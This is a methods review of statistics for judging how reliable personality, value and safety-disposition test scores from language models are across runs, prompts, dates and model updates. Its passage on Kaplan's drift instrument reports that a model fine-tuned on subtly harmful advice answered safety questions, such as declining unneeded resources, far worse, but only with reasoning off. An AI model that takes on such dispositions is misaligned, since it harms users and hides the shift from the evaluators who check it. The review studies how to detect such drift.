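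Although 83% of the answers are identical, the ICC is about zero. The ICC compares changes over time with differences between respondents, and there are almost no differences between respondents here because nearly every rating is 4. The two combinations that produced a 5 did so in only one of the two months, so no difference between respondents lasted.

Suppose that model A had answered two points lower throughout, with 2s and a single 3. The same two ratings change by one point, 83% of the answers are still identical, and the average standard deviation is still 0.12. But the ICC rises to 0.92, because the data now contain a large and lasting difference between A and the other two models. Hedge and colleagues likewise point out that, with the same measurement error, a test is less reliable in a group of people who resemble one another. A low ICC is therefore weak evidence that models are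 erratic, and may only mean that the models' scores on the test are too similar to distinguish them.

### When every score shifts

Now suppose that A has the lower ratings in March, and that all three models rate every wording exactly one point lower in June. The table compares this case with the two earlier ones.

| Statistic | Original data | Model A two points lower | Every June rating one point below March |
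|---|---|---|---|
| Identical answers | 83% | 83% | 0% |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.09 | 0.68 | −0.05 |
| Average standard deviation between dates | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.71 |
| Pearson correlation | −0.09 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| ICC, consistency | −0.09 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| ICC, absolute agreement | −0.10 | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Adding the same constant to every score changes every answer but leaves the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the old and new scores perfect. The correlation therefore would not detect a model update that made all the models less extraverted by the same amount.

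The ICC has two versions that treat such a shift differently. The formula above is for absolute agreement. The consistency version leaves out the variance between sessions, so the shift doesn't affect it. Liljequist and colleagues advise calculating both, because a consistency value well above the absolute agreement value suggests a systematic shift. Qin, Nelson and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing test–retest reliability of patient-reported outcome measures using intraclass correlation coefficients*, note that researchers have not agreed on the best formula for retests, so readers of a paper that reports only "the ICC" can't be sure which formula it used.

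Papers should also state whether the ICC describes single answers or averages. If single runs have an ICC of 0.50, the average of four runs has an ICC of 0.80. *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States* (2026), in which models judged users' states, reports ICCs for several measures of 0.93 to 0.99 for single runs and above 0.999 for averages of four. The higher figures apply only to people who also average four runs.

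Correlations and standard deviations can lead to different conclusions about consistency in practice too. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a model scored 30 texts five times each at three temperatures. As the temperature rose from 0 to 1, the typical standard deviation of a text's scores rose from 0.07 to 1.01, but the rank correlation between the average scores and the texts' intended levels stayed at about 0.88. The levels were far enough apart that averaging five noisier scores still ranked the texts about as well.

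A correlation across questionnaire items can be high even when the two sets of answers come from different respondents, because almost any respondent, human or model, will agree more with "I am considerate" than with "I start quarrels". *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) avoids this by subtracting each item's average before correlating people's answers on two occasions. For 2,058 people retested after about four weeks, the resulting correlation was 0.61.

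### Cronbach's alpha

Cronbach's alpha measures whether the items of a scale go together within one administration. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) gives the formula for k items:

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − Σσ_i² / σ_X²)

Here σ_i² is the variance of item i across respondents, and σ_X² is the variance of their total scores. If respondents who score high on one item also score high on the others, σ_X² is much larger than the sum of the item variances, and alpha approaches 1.

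*Making sense of Cronbach's alpha* explains that a high alpha does not prove that the items measure a single construct. Alpha also rises with the number of items. *Assessing behavioral and psychological symptoms of dementia* cites a calculation for a scale that mixes three unrelated dimensions, with item correlations of only 0.30. The scale's alpha rises from 0.28 with six items to 0.64 with 18.

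Alpha is a bad fit for repeated runs of one model because it needs respondents who differ from one another. If each item is asked in its own conversation, the random draws for different items are unrelated, so alpha will be close to zero however steady the model is. If the answers never vary, alpha is undefined. If all the items are asked in one conversation, the model can raise alpha by matching its earlier answers. Treating runs as respondents is also pseudoreplication, a mistake that *We need more replication research* criticises in studies of people.

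It makes more sense to calculate alpha across different models or personas, but the usual cut-offs may still mislead. *Elder-Sim* (2026), which simulates elderly people, follows the convention that an alpha of 0.90 or more is "excellent". In human scales, an alpha that high can be a sign that the items are nearly the same. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* points out that simulated respondents can also reach a high alpha because their answers rise and fall together, even though those answers vary less than real people's.

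### Mean-level, rank-order and ipsative stability

The statistics so far describe one score at a time, but a personality or value test produces several scores, which together form a profile. Personality psychologists distinguish three ways a profile can be stable, and *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives* (Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues, 2023) applies these distinctions to language models.

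Mean-level stability concerns whether the average score moves. The usual measure is Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the pooled standard deviation:

d = (M₁ − M₂) / s_pooled

The result depends heavily on where that standard deviation comes from. In human studies it reflects differences between people. Kovač and colleagues asked each question with 50 random orders of the answer options and treated the orders like participants, an analogy they call imperfect. A 0.3-point change in score gives a d of 0.3 if the standard deviation between people is 1, but a d of 3 if the standard deviation between option orders is 0.1. A model whose scores vary less between option orders can therefore have a larger d, so comparisons with d from human studies need care.

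Rank-order stability is the degree to which respondents keep their order on a trait. *Stick to your Role!* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Jack valuing tradition more than Jane does on both occasions. Jack and Jane can be two models, or two personas that one model plays. The tester correlates the respondents' scores on the two occasions, then averages the correlations over traits. This can reveal changes that the respondents' average score hides. If half of the respondents come to value benevolence more and the other half less, the average may stay the same even if their order changes.

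Ipsative stability is whether one respondent keeps the same order of traits, for example whether Jack values tradition more than benevolence each time. The tester measures it by correlating the respondent's whole profile across two occasions. Of the three, only this and a simple change in the mean make sense for a single model without a comparison group.

But ipsative correlations can easily be high when different models have similar profiles. Suppose one model scores 4.5 for openness, 4.2 for conscientiousness, 3.2 for extraversion, 4.6 for agreeableness and 1.8 for neuroticism, and another scores 4.2, 4.5, 3.6, 4.4 and 1.5 on the same traits. Their profiles correlate at 0.96, mainly because both have low neuroticism. A correlation of 0.96 between one model's profiles in March and June would be no higher than the correlation between these two different models. A tester should therefore report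 the correlation between different models as a baseline.

The choice of statistic matters because when Kovač and colleagues compared six models in 2023, a different model was steadiest on each of the three measures. They left out models that failed the task, for example by giving the same response to every question.

### The noise-to-signal ratio

Another approach is to compare a model's unsteadiness with the differences between models. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, define a noise-to-signal ratio for each model and question:

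NSR = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

σ_seed is the standard deviation of the model's answers over ten runs with different random seeds, and σ_prompt is the standard deviation over 30 versions of the system prompt. σ_culture is the between-model spread, meaning the standard deviation of the models' average answers to that question. A ratio above 1 means that the noise is larger than the typical difference between models, so the answer says little about how this model differs from the rest.

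Adding the standard deviations for seed and prompt noise is cautious, because if the two kinds of noise are independent, their combined standard deviation is √(σ_seed² + σ_prompt²), which is smaller than the sum. With values of 0.3 and 0.4 and a between-model spread of 0.6, the ratio of noise to spread is 1.17 using the sum and 0.83 using the square root. The threshold of 1 is therefore a convention, and results close to it could fall on either side depending on how the noise is combined.

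A more serious weakness is that the ratio rises when models resemble one another, even if each is steady. In the invented data, model B's March ratings (4, 4, 5, 4) have a standard deviation of 0.50. Suppose repeated runs never vary, so σ_seed is 0. The three models' March averages are 4.0, 4.25 and 4.0, with a standard deviation of 0.14, which gives B a ratio of 3.5. If A answers two points lower and B's answers stay the same, the between-model standard deviation grows to 1.23 and B's ratio falls to 0.41.

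A low median ratio can also hide a model whose answers are unstable. For a question about homosexuality, the median ratio was only 0.57, yet Claude Sonnet 4.6 departed from its original answer in 25 of 29 rewordings. It is best to report the three standard deviations along with the ratio, so that readers can see whether a high ratio comes from noisy answers or from models that answer similarly. Nguyen and Ahmad call the ratio a check of reliability, not validity.

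### Generalizability theory

An ICC or a kappa usually covers one source of variation at a time. Generalizability theory splits the variance of the ratings among several sources at once, such as items, wordings, runs and models. If every model answers every item in every wording, the rating from one run is a sum:

X = μ + model + item + wording + (model × item) + (model × wording) + (item × wording) + (model × item × wording) + run

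μ is the overall average. The variance of the model term, σ²_m, is the signal, because it reflects lasting differences between models. The interactions with model are noise. For example, the model × wording term is large if a paraphrase raises one model's score and lowers another's. The item and wording terms affect all models equally, so they don't change the models' order.

With I items, W wordings and R runs of each, the error in ranking the models is:

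σ²_error = σ²_mi/I + σ²_mw/W + σ²_miw/(I × W) + σ²_run/(I × W × R)

The generalizability coefficient, σ²_m / (σ²_m + σ²_error), is suitable for ranking, like a consistency ICC. If the level of the score matters, for example in a comparison with a human average, the tester uses the dependability coefficient, which adds the item, wording and item × wording variances to the error, each divided by the number of conditions averaged.

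Once a pilot study has provided the variances, a decision study tries different values of I, W and R in the formula to find the best design. Suppose the pilot gives σ²_m = 0.20, σ²_mi = 0.30, σ²_mw = 0.10, σ²_miw = 0.20 and σ²_run = 0.20 (again invented).

| Design | Queries per model | Generalizability coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 10 items, 1 wording, 1 run | 10 | 0.54 |
| 10 items, 1 wording, 5 runs | 50 | 0.56 |
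| 50 items, 1 wording, 1 run | 50 | 0.64 |
| 10 items, 5 wordings, 1 run | 50 | 0.78 |

As in the earlier BFI-44 example, adding new wordings reduces the error more than adding runs, because extra runs reduce only the part that comes from the random draw. Extra runs are still useful when the tester cares about only one exact prompt or needs to know how much of the variation comes from the random draw.

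Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, shows that agreement between runs alone can overstate consistency. In his simulated data, three models rate 120 texts by language learners, so the ratings should tell the texts apart, and differences between models are a source of error. Agreement between runs of one model and prompt was between 0.91 and 0.94 by Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa. But the generalizability coefficient was only 0.74 when he counted differences between prompts and models as error. Five runs raised it to 0.78, while two prompts with two models raised it to 0.88 with fewer queries. In the applications to real data in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), one or two factors, most often the choice of judge model, caused most of the variance, and extra runs mattered much less.

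The right number of runs still depends on the questions. Żatuchin (2026), in *The Dice Roll Method*, studied which brands models recommend. With five runs, the coefficient was 0.96 across 250 different questions but only 0.27 across five versions of one question, which had few real differences to detect. An earlier version of the paper recommended fixed numbers of runs, but he withdrew that advice because it was based on synthetic data. To reach a coefficient of 0.80, he now suggests running a pilot and using n = 4 × (variance between runs / variance between questions). Żatuchin works for a company that sells the method, but this rule follows from the coefficient's formula.

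The estimates can be very uncertain. From only three models, Kishore estimated the variance between models at 0.077, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.020 to 4.136. He recommends six to ten wordings, and *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) also finds that three are too few for a precise estimate.

The tester must also decide whether the conclusion applies only to the ten items in the test or to extraversion items in general. If it applies only to those ten, the model × item differences count as signal, and the coefficient in the design with five wordings rises from 0.78 to 0.89. Errors that repeat in every measurement also count as signal. For example, Kishore built a preference for long texts into his simulated models, and the reliability statistics did not reveal it.

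### Which statistic to use

Most studies can prevent the misunderstandings above by reporting one statistic in scale points and one that compares models. The table lists a suitable statistic for each question and what to report with it.

| Question | Statistic | Report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model give the same answer again? | Share of identical answers | How often it gives each answer |
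| How far does a rating move between wordings? | Standard deviation across wordings | The length of the scale |
| Did an update shift the scores? | Difference between averages, in scale points | ICC for absolute agreement |
| Do models keep their order on a trait? | Rank-order correlation or ICC for consistency | The between-model spread |
| Does one model keep its own order of traits? | Ipsative correlation | The same correlation between different models |
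| Do the items of a scale go together? | Cronbach's alpha across models or personas | The number of items and respondents |
| Does a model differ from the others by more than its own noise? | Noise-to-signal ratio | The three standard deviations |
| Should the next study add items, wordings or runs? | Generalizability theory with a decision study | Confidence intervals for the variances |

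## Repeating the test over days, months and model updates

Researchers use "stability over time" for three different comparisons. They may give a questionnaire to an unchanged model snapshot on different days, repeat it early and late in one long conversation, or give it before and after a provider replaces the model offered under the same name.

If a model's snapshot is unchanged and each session starts a new conversation, results can differ between sessions only because of sampling noise and the small server effects described earlier, however far apart the sessions are. The weights stay the same, and nothing carries over from earlier conversations. Within a long conversation, answers can drift even though the weights are fixed, because the earlier turns are part of the input for every new answer. Replacing the model changes the weights themselves. A tester who finds that a score changed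 between March and June needs to know which of these situations applies to interpret the change.

### The retests of 2022 to 2024

The first retests used models that are now several generations old, so the scores are out of date, but the designs are still worth examining. In *Assessing the nature of large language models*, Speed (2023) gave GPT-3.5 a set of cognitive and personality tests on 1, 2 and 9 June and 10 July 2023, typing every item into OpenAI's chat interface. In the Remote Associations Task, the model had to find a word that goes with three others, such as "soda" for "fountain", "baking" and "pop". It solved between two and ten of the 22 triplets (9% to 45%). Its scores on five insight problems ranged from 1.5 to 3.5, and it never solved either of the analytic problems.

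Some of this variation came from the scoring. Speed gave no credit when the model named the right word but explained it wrongly, for example by pairing "bank" with "note" to make "notebook". On 10 July the model made such errors on ten of the 22 triplets.

The Big Five scores also changed, except for neuroticism, which was 3.25 every time. It was 3.25 even when GPT-3.5 played a person with negative traits and when Speed tested other models, although the answers to individual items differed. Speed could not explain the identical scores, which are a reason to check the scoring before calling the trait stable.

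Speed calculated no retest coefficient and had no control over the model version. GPT-3.5 had readily pretended not to be an AI in June, but by 28 July it was refusing to, and Speed had to stop the second administration of a clinical inventory at item 190. The service had evidently changed, and it may already have changed before the July session.

In *Personality testing of large language models*, Bodroža, Dinić and Bojić (2024) tested seven models twice, five days apart: GPT-3 in December 2022 and the others in June 2024. They report no model updates between the two sessions. The tests had 21 scales, including five from the BFI-2 (a newer version of the Big Five Inventory), seven from the HEXACO-100 (which adds honesty–humility to the traits) and three for "dark" traits such as Machiavellianism. The table shows how many scales had acceptable repeatability, defined as an intraclass correlation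 (ICC) of at least 0.50 for the average of the two sessions, with a 95% confidence interval that excluded zero.

| Model | BFI-2 (5 scales) | HEXACO-100 (7) | Dark traits (3) | Other (6) | All 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 17 |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 15 |
| GPT-3.5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 14 |
| GPT-3 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 11 |
| Mixtral | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| GPT-4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
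| Gemini | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

(Bodroža and colleagues count 16 scales for GPT-4o, but only 15 of their coefficients meet both conditions.)

GPT-4 and Gemini look very unstable here, but a scale can fail even when a model's answers barely change. Public self-consciousness, or concern about how one appears to others, failed in all seven models. Gemini's failure was real. Judging by the average and standard deviation of its two totals, it scored 3 in one session and 17 in the other on a scale from 0 to 21. Mixtral scored 0 both times, but the coefficients are undefined when the answers never vary. GPT-3.5's totals differed by only one point, yet its kappa was 0 because nearly all its answers were the same, as explained in the previous section. A trait score can also repeat when the answers behind it change. GPT-4's average for conscientiousness was 3.67 in both sessions, although the kappa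 for its answers to the items was −0.20.

The five-day interval probably did not affect these results. If the models had not changed, the coefficients measure how much two single runs differ, and two sessions on the same afternoon would have produced similar coefficients. Bodroža and colleagues did not run that comparison. Their data are better evidence of run-to-run noise than of the "limited temporal stability" mentioned in their subtitle.

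In *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models*, Huang, Jiao and colleagues (2023) gave the BFI-44 to GPT-3.5-Turbo every two weeks from mid-September 2023 to late January 2024, while OpenAI moved from version 0613 to version 1106. The average score for each trait changed little. Conscientiousness had the widest range, from 4.00 to 4.28, and neuroticism the narrowest, from 2.20 to 2.36.

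For each trait, Huang and colleagues compared the highest and the lowest measurement with the overall average. Nine of the ten differences were not significant. The exception was the highest value for agreeableness, 4.37 against an average of 4.20. They concluded that the updates had caused no variation. The tests do not quite support this, because a non-significant difference may still be real, and none of the tests compared the months before the switch with the months after it. The agreeableness result may also be due to chance, because picking the most extreme of about ten dates makes a significant difference more likely. The narrow ranges are better evidence of stability than the significance tests, since no trait's average moved by more than 0.28 points on a five-point scale.

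An update a few months earlier had greatly changed other answers. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 0.1. On one task, judging whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

Most of the drop in GPT-4's accuracy came from a change in how it responded to the instruction to think step by step, rather than from worse arithmetic. The March version followed the instruction, in answers that averaged 638 characters. The June version did not, and its answers of about four characters almost always called the number composite, which was correct for half the list. When Chen and colleagues asked for the answer alone, accuracy fell only from 59.6% in March to 51.0% in June.

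Chen and colleagues also report the mismatch, the share of prompts on which the two versions give different final answers. A second arithmetic task was to count the "happy" numbers in an interval (those whose digits, squared and summed over and over, end at 1). GPT-3.5's accuracy on it rose from 30.6% to 48.2%, but 77.2% of its answers changed. Accuracy changed much less than the answers did because many answers went from one wrong number to another, or from right to wrong. Tests of personality and values have no answer key, so the mismatch is more useful for them than accuracy. The June version of GPT-4 also answered opinion survey questions less often than the March version, so a value profile from June would have had more missing data.

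The personality scores that Huang and colleagues tracked changed much less than the arithmetic results that Chen and colleagues reported, but this doesn't show that personality scores are more stable across updates. The two studies covered different updates, and nobody gave both kinds of test before and after the same one.

### A baseline for change: the null test

Any two runs of a test differ a little even when the model hasn't changed, so testers need to know the size of that variation before they can interpret a retest. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, measures it with a null test. The tester takes two independent samples of answers from the same model and compares them exactly as if one came from before an update and the other from after it. Any difference between the samples is noise, because the model is the same.

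Kaplan's questions concern safety, for example whether a model turns down resources that it doesn't need for its task. He put 180 such questions twice to each of 40 versions and configurations of two small open models, and recorded how often the answers were acceptable. The two samples typically differed by about 3 percentage points, but the average difference was only 0.6 points because positive and negative differences partly cancelled. The 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in two of the 40 comparisons, as expected by chance. A change of 3 points on this test would therefore be little evidence that a model had changed.

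Among earlier work, Kaplan singles out Chen and colleagues, who asked the same version again and got a different answer 2.8% and 7.0% of the time. A mismatch of 77% is far higher.

The same reasoning works for a questionnaire. Suppose a tester gives the BFI-44 to a model once in March and once in June, and 12 of the 44 ratings change. In a null test in March, two runs differed on 10% of the items, so an unchanged model would change 4.4 ratings on average. If the items vary independently, the binomial distribution gives a 7% probability of eight or more changes and a 3% probability of nine or more. Nine is therefore the smallest number of changes that is significant at the usual 5% level, and 12 are good evidence that the model changed. If the two runs in the null test had differed on 25% of the items, the expected number of changes would be 11, and 12 would be unremarkable.

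For a trait score, the calculation uses the standard deviation between runs, s. With n runs on each date, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

SE = s × √(2/n)

A measured difference is significant at the 5% level if it is larger than 1.96 standard errors. But the test would miss a true change of exactly that size half the time, because noise makes the measured difference too small as often as too large. Kaplan therefore reports the minimum detectable drift of 2.8 standard errors, the true change that a test would detect 80% of the time. The table gives both figures for an extraversion score with s = 0.20.

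| Runs per date | Standard error | Smallest significant difference | Minimum detectable change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 20 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.18 |

Most of the early retests ran the test only once per date, so a model's score would have to change by more than half a point before anyone could distinguish the change from noise. That is about twice the widest range in Huang and colleagues' series.

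When the difference is not significant, the tester should report how large a change could have gone undetected. Suppose that with 20 runs per date, the score rises by 0.04 and the 90% confidence interval is −0.06 to 0.14. The tester can then rule out a change of more than 0.14 points in either direction, a limit Kaplan calls an equivalence bound. Reporting this bound is much more useful than reporting "no significant change", which a very small study would also find.

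These standard errors cover only the variation from random sampling, for one fixed set of wordings. Another language model produced Kaplan's 180 questions by paraphrasing each of 30 basic questions six ways. Kaplan treated each group of six as one unit in the statistics because answers to paraphrases resemble one another. He also found that the unmodified model's results varied by up to about 3 points between servers, which two samples from the same server would not reveal. Collecting the two baseline samples on different days is safer.

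Testers should also keep the reasoning setting the same or test with reasoning both on and off. Kaplan trained one of the models on medical advice, three quarters of which was subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the rate of acceptable answers was 1.2 points lower than after training on correct advice only, well within the noise. With reasoning off, the same weights gave a rate 30.4 points lower. A retest in the default mode, with reasoning on, would have missed this difference.

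### Chatbots day by day

Most people use a chatbot through an app or a website, where they can't choose a snapshot. Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, questioned five chatbot configurations this way twice a day for 30 days, from 13 September to 12 October 2026. They were Mistral's chatbot, Gemini Flash, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 at two effort settings. Each time, the chatbots rated the long-term effect of 40 actions by American presidents from −5 to +5, and of 15 imaginary reforms from 1 to 5. These ratings resemble the opinions that standard value surveys ask for, although the test is not such a survey.

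The second run of each day came immediately after the first, so every day included a null test. Two runs on the same day differed by 0.27 to 0.39 points per action for the Claude and Gemini models, and by 0.55 for Mistral. Runs on consecutive days differed by a further 0.08 to 0.20 points. Vasilyev attributes this extra difference to the order of the items, which he shuffled every day but kept the same for both runs of a day. A null test with identical prompts will understate the noise if the prompts change between dates. Except for Mistral, runs 25 days apart differed by only 0.06 to 0.14 points more than runs one day apart.

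These averages conceal sudden changes. Vasilyev found three that left little or no trace in the interface:

- Mistral merged two versions of its interface in the middle of the month. The chatbot's average confidence in its ratings of the actions fell from 4.05 to 2.92 on a five-point scale and stayed there.
- On six days, Sonnet 5 stated that its knowledge ended in August 2026 instead of January. On those days its comments were about 16% longer, and it rated the reforms as less controversial.
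- On five days between 15 and 21 September, Opus 5 became more neutral. It gave a rating of zero to 8% of the actions at one effort setting and 14% at the other, compared with at most 2.5% at other times. This stopped on the day that Anthropic released Opus 5.5.

Vasilyev looked at the data before choosing the five Opus days, which exaggerates the contrast. But 11 of 12 measures also differed significantly when he compared all days before the release of Opus 5.5 with all days after it. The cause is unknown, but Anthropic's published system prompt for Opus 5 did not change in this period.

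Testing Opus 5 on only two dates could have shown either a clear change (15 and 30 September) or stability (14 and 30 September). Several dates are therefore better than two, even if each has fewer runs.

### Whether a snapshot stays the same

A dated snapshot should avoid such surprises. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, tested this with the snapshot gpt-4.1-2025-04-14. The model read a start-up pitch, in which the founder's name and university varied, and decided how much to invest. Facchini made 5,400 requests in September 2025 and repeated them with identical prompts in September 2026 and again five weeks later. The difference between the last two runs serves as a baseline for judging the change over the year.

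The model favoured founders from elite universities all three times. The standardised difference, Cohen's d, was 0.47 in 2025, 0.37 a year later and 0.38 after another five weeks. A preference for founders with French names over those with White American names fell from 0.30 to 0.00 over the year and was 0.07 five weeks later. The study's nine effects together changed significantly over the year (p = 0.005), but in the strictest analysis no single effect did after correction for multiple tests. For four of the nine, the change over the year was at least four times the change over the five weeks.

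This is moderate evidence that a snapshot can change. Facchini's program did not save the name of the model that answered in 2025, so only the program's code indicates which model it was. The baseline is also a single repeat, and answers sometimes change within five weeks. For example, Claude Fable 5.1's preference for elite universities rose significantly between the September and October tests, from 0.71 to 0.88.

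Long retests are also limited in practice because the original model may no longer be available. Of the four models that Facchini tested in 2025, only GPT-4.1 was still available by the same route a year later. The others had successors, and the pattern of effects differed significantly in all four comparisons between an old model and its successor. A retest with a successor therefore measures the stability of the product rather than that of the original model.

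In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) define a silent update as a change that noticeably affects a system's behaviour but is not publicly disclosed. A provider can make such a change without altering the model's weights, for example by editing the system prompt, a safety filter, the search tool or the rules that decide which model handles a request. A provider can also update the model behind an alias. DeepSeek has used the name "deepseek-chat" for several model versions since May 2024. Kaplan cites a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same alias, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

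Abraham and Bucknall examined the documentation of nine providers. All nine offer dated or otherwise versioned model names, but only five have documented names that keep a user on one snapshot, and only two publish a central list of which snapshot each alias points to. None publishes enough for an outsider to verify that the model answering a request is the one described in the safety documentation. Neither a temperature of 0 nor a fixed seed guarantees that the provider is still serving the same snapshot.

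A tester can't eliminate this uncertainty, but some precautions make a changed score easier to interpret. One is to save the model name returned with each answer, which shows when the provider has openly replaced the model. Another is to test a stored copy of an open model on the same dates as a control, since its weights can't change. If its scores move as much as the commercial model's, the cause is probably the tester's own prompts or software.

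### Change within one conversation

Drift within a conversation matters most to researchers who have a model play a person at length, such as a patient for trainee therapists to practise with. In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) instructed seven models to play people with slight, moderate or strong symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. The models first rated their own symptoms in thousands of separate conversations, using a questionnaire scored from 0 to 36. Their ratings were fairly consistent, with a standard deviation between 1.5 and 4.0 points depending on the persona. The persona accounted for 92.3% of the variance, but a high share was almost inevitable because the three personas' average scores (1.2, 18.5 and 29.0) were so far apart.

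In a second experiment, each model talked for 18 turns with a neutral partner who asked simple questions. After turns 6, 12 and 18, the model filled in the questionnaire, and three language models acting as observers rated the symptoms they saw in the transcript so far. The self-ratings hardly moved. For the persona with strong symptoms, the average rose by 0.2 points between turns 6 and 18. The observers' ratings of the same persona fell by 3.5 points, and those of the moderate persona by 2.4. The fall for strong symptoms was largest for GPT-5.1 (5.5 points) and smallest for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (1.6).

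The models kept describing themselves as instructed while showing fewer of the symptoms. The later ratings also covered the early turns, so the fall in the last turns alone may have been steeper. Part of the fall may be due to the conversation itself, because calm, simple questions give a speaker few occasions to show impatience or disorganisation. The three observers agreed less as the conversation went on (their ICC fell from 0.83 to 0.69).

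Self-ratings can drift too. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs*, used five published case descriptions of patients whose real questionnaire scores are known. Over nine exchanges, the scores of four of the five models rose by 0.08 to 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 6, a small but statistically significant increase. The fifth model's fell by 0.09, which was not significant.

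The models' ratings were very consistent across separate conversations. For 30% of the combinations of item and condition, all the runs, usually 50, gave exactly the same rating. A retest would have shown excellent reliability, even though the average scores of the six models in that experiment were 0.7 to 1.8 points above the real patients' scores. The upward drift in long conversations moved most models' scores further from the correct value.

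A tester who repeats a questionnaire within a conversation should also keep the model from copying its earlier ratings. One way is to copy the conversation at each checkpoint, give the questionnaire in the copy, and continue the original without it.

### The gap for cultural values and cognitive tests

Personality has by far the most retest evidence. Of the studies above, only Bodroža and colleagues calculated ordinary retest coefficients for standard questionnaires, and almost all of their scales concern personality or self-presentation. The exception is a three-question measure of political orientation, and for most models its confidence intervals are too wide to be useful. Gemini's interval for a single session ran from −0.95 to 0.95.

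None of these studies repeated Hofstede's Values Survey Module or the World Values Survey over time. The closest evidence concerns politics and morals. Vasilyev cites work by Nogueira and colleagues, who questioned ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude every week for 36 weeks and found a small shift to the right, often when a company released a new model. He also cites Cen and colleagues, who put questions to twelve models nearly every day in the months around the 2024 US election. Some answers drifted slowly and others jumped, and some of the jumps matched no known update. Kaplan mentions a study by Naser of changes in moral values across successive versions of 14 models. Applying these results to cultural dimensions such as individualism would be risky, because those dimensions combine answers to very different questions.

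The evidence on cognitive ability comes from Speed's four sessions, reported without a coefficient, and from the arithmetic tasks of Chen and colleagues, which are not tests designed for people. Both studies used models from 2023. When a factual test is repeated, an answer may also change because the fact itself has changed.

The gap for values could be filled with only 4,800 queries per model, enough to ask Hofstede's 24 questions 20 times on each of ten dates.

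## How personality scores change with the prompt

Researchers disagree about whether personality scores stay stable when the prompt changes, and some draw opposite conclusions from similar standard deviations. Huang, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *On the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models*, found that GPT-3.5's trait scores had standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.4 across 2,500 prompts, and judged this satisfactory. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, found standard deviations above 0.3 even in the largest models, and concluded that current models may lack the "architectural foundations" for consistent behaviour.

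Both studies used the BFI-44 and its five-point scale, but Huang and colleagues' figure is for a trait score, which averages eight to ten items. Tosato and colleagues' figure is for the answers to a single item, which normally vary more than an average does. Huang and colleagues, who report stability, therefore found at least as much variation as Tosato and colleagues, who report instability, although Huang and colleagues also changed more about the prompt, including the language.

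### Reliability across simulated people

*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023) provides the best-known evidence for reliable scores. The researchers gave 18 models the 300-item IPIP-NEO, the BFI-44 and 11 related tests. Each prompt combined one of 50 short self-descriptions (such as "I like to remodel homes") with one of five introductory phrases and one of five answer formats. The researchers treated each of the 1,250 combinations as a separate respondent. Each model saw one item at a time, so item order could not affect its answers.

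Reliability, measured with Cronbach's alpha and two related coefficients, depended mostly on instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests instead of continuing a text. The coefficients averaged in the mid to high 0.90s for the instruction-tuned Flan-PaLM 62B. For PaLM 62B, a model of the same size without this training, alpha ranged from −0.55 to 0.67. Reliability also rose with size among the Flan-PaLM models, from acceptable in the smallest to excellent in the largest. The average correlation between scores from the two personality inventories was 0.90 for GPT-4o but about zero for the untuned Llama 2 models.

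These coefficients measure only whether answers to a scale's items vary together, so high values do not show that the score stays the same when the prompt changes. Suppose that, after reverse scoring, a model rates every extraversion item 4 with one introductory phrase and 3 with another. Its extraversion score then depends entirely on the phrase, but alpha is exactly 1.

Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli (2023), in *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality*, object to the use of simulated respondents, which they compare to asking one person to act out many characters and then using the results to show that the test is reliable. The objection is convincing if the aim is to describe the model's own personality. It is weaker if the model will play survey respondents, because the researcher then needs to know how coherent its characters are.

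### A grid of 2,500 prompts

Huang and colleagues varied the prompt without assigning the models characters. Their paper is the published version of the study that retested models every two weeks. They used every combination of five instructions, five wordings of each item, ten languages, five kinds of option label and two option orders, which makes 2,500 settings. They ran four models at temperature 0 and showed each one 17 to 27 items at a time in random order.

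GPT-3.5's average scores for each of the 27 variants, such as French or lowercase letters, were usually within 0.15 points of its averages for all other settings. Only 7 of the 135 differences were larger. But each average covers at least 250 settings, so it can hide problems that arise only in certain combinations. In 77 settings (3%), the profile was far from the rest, and nearly all of these combined numbered options, a scale on which 1 meant "strongly agree", and either Arabic or Chinese. The model probably applied the scale in reverse.

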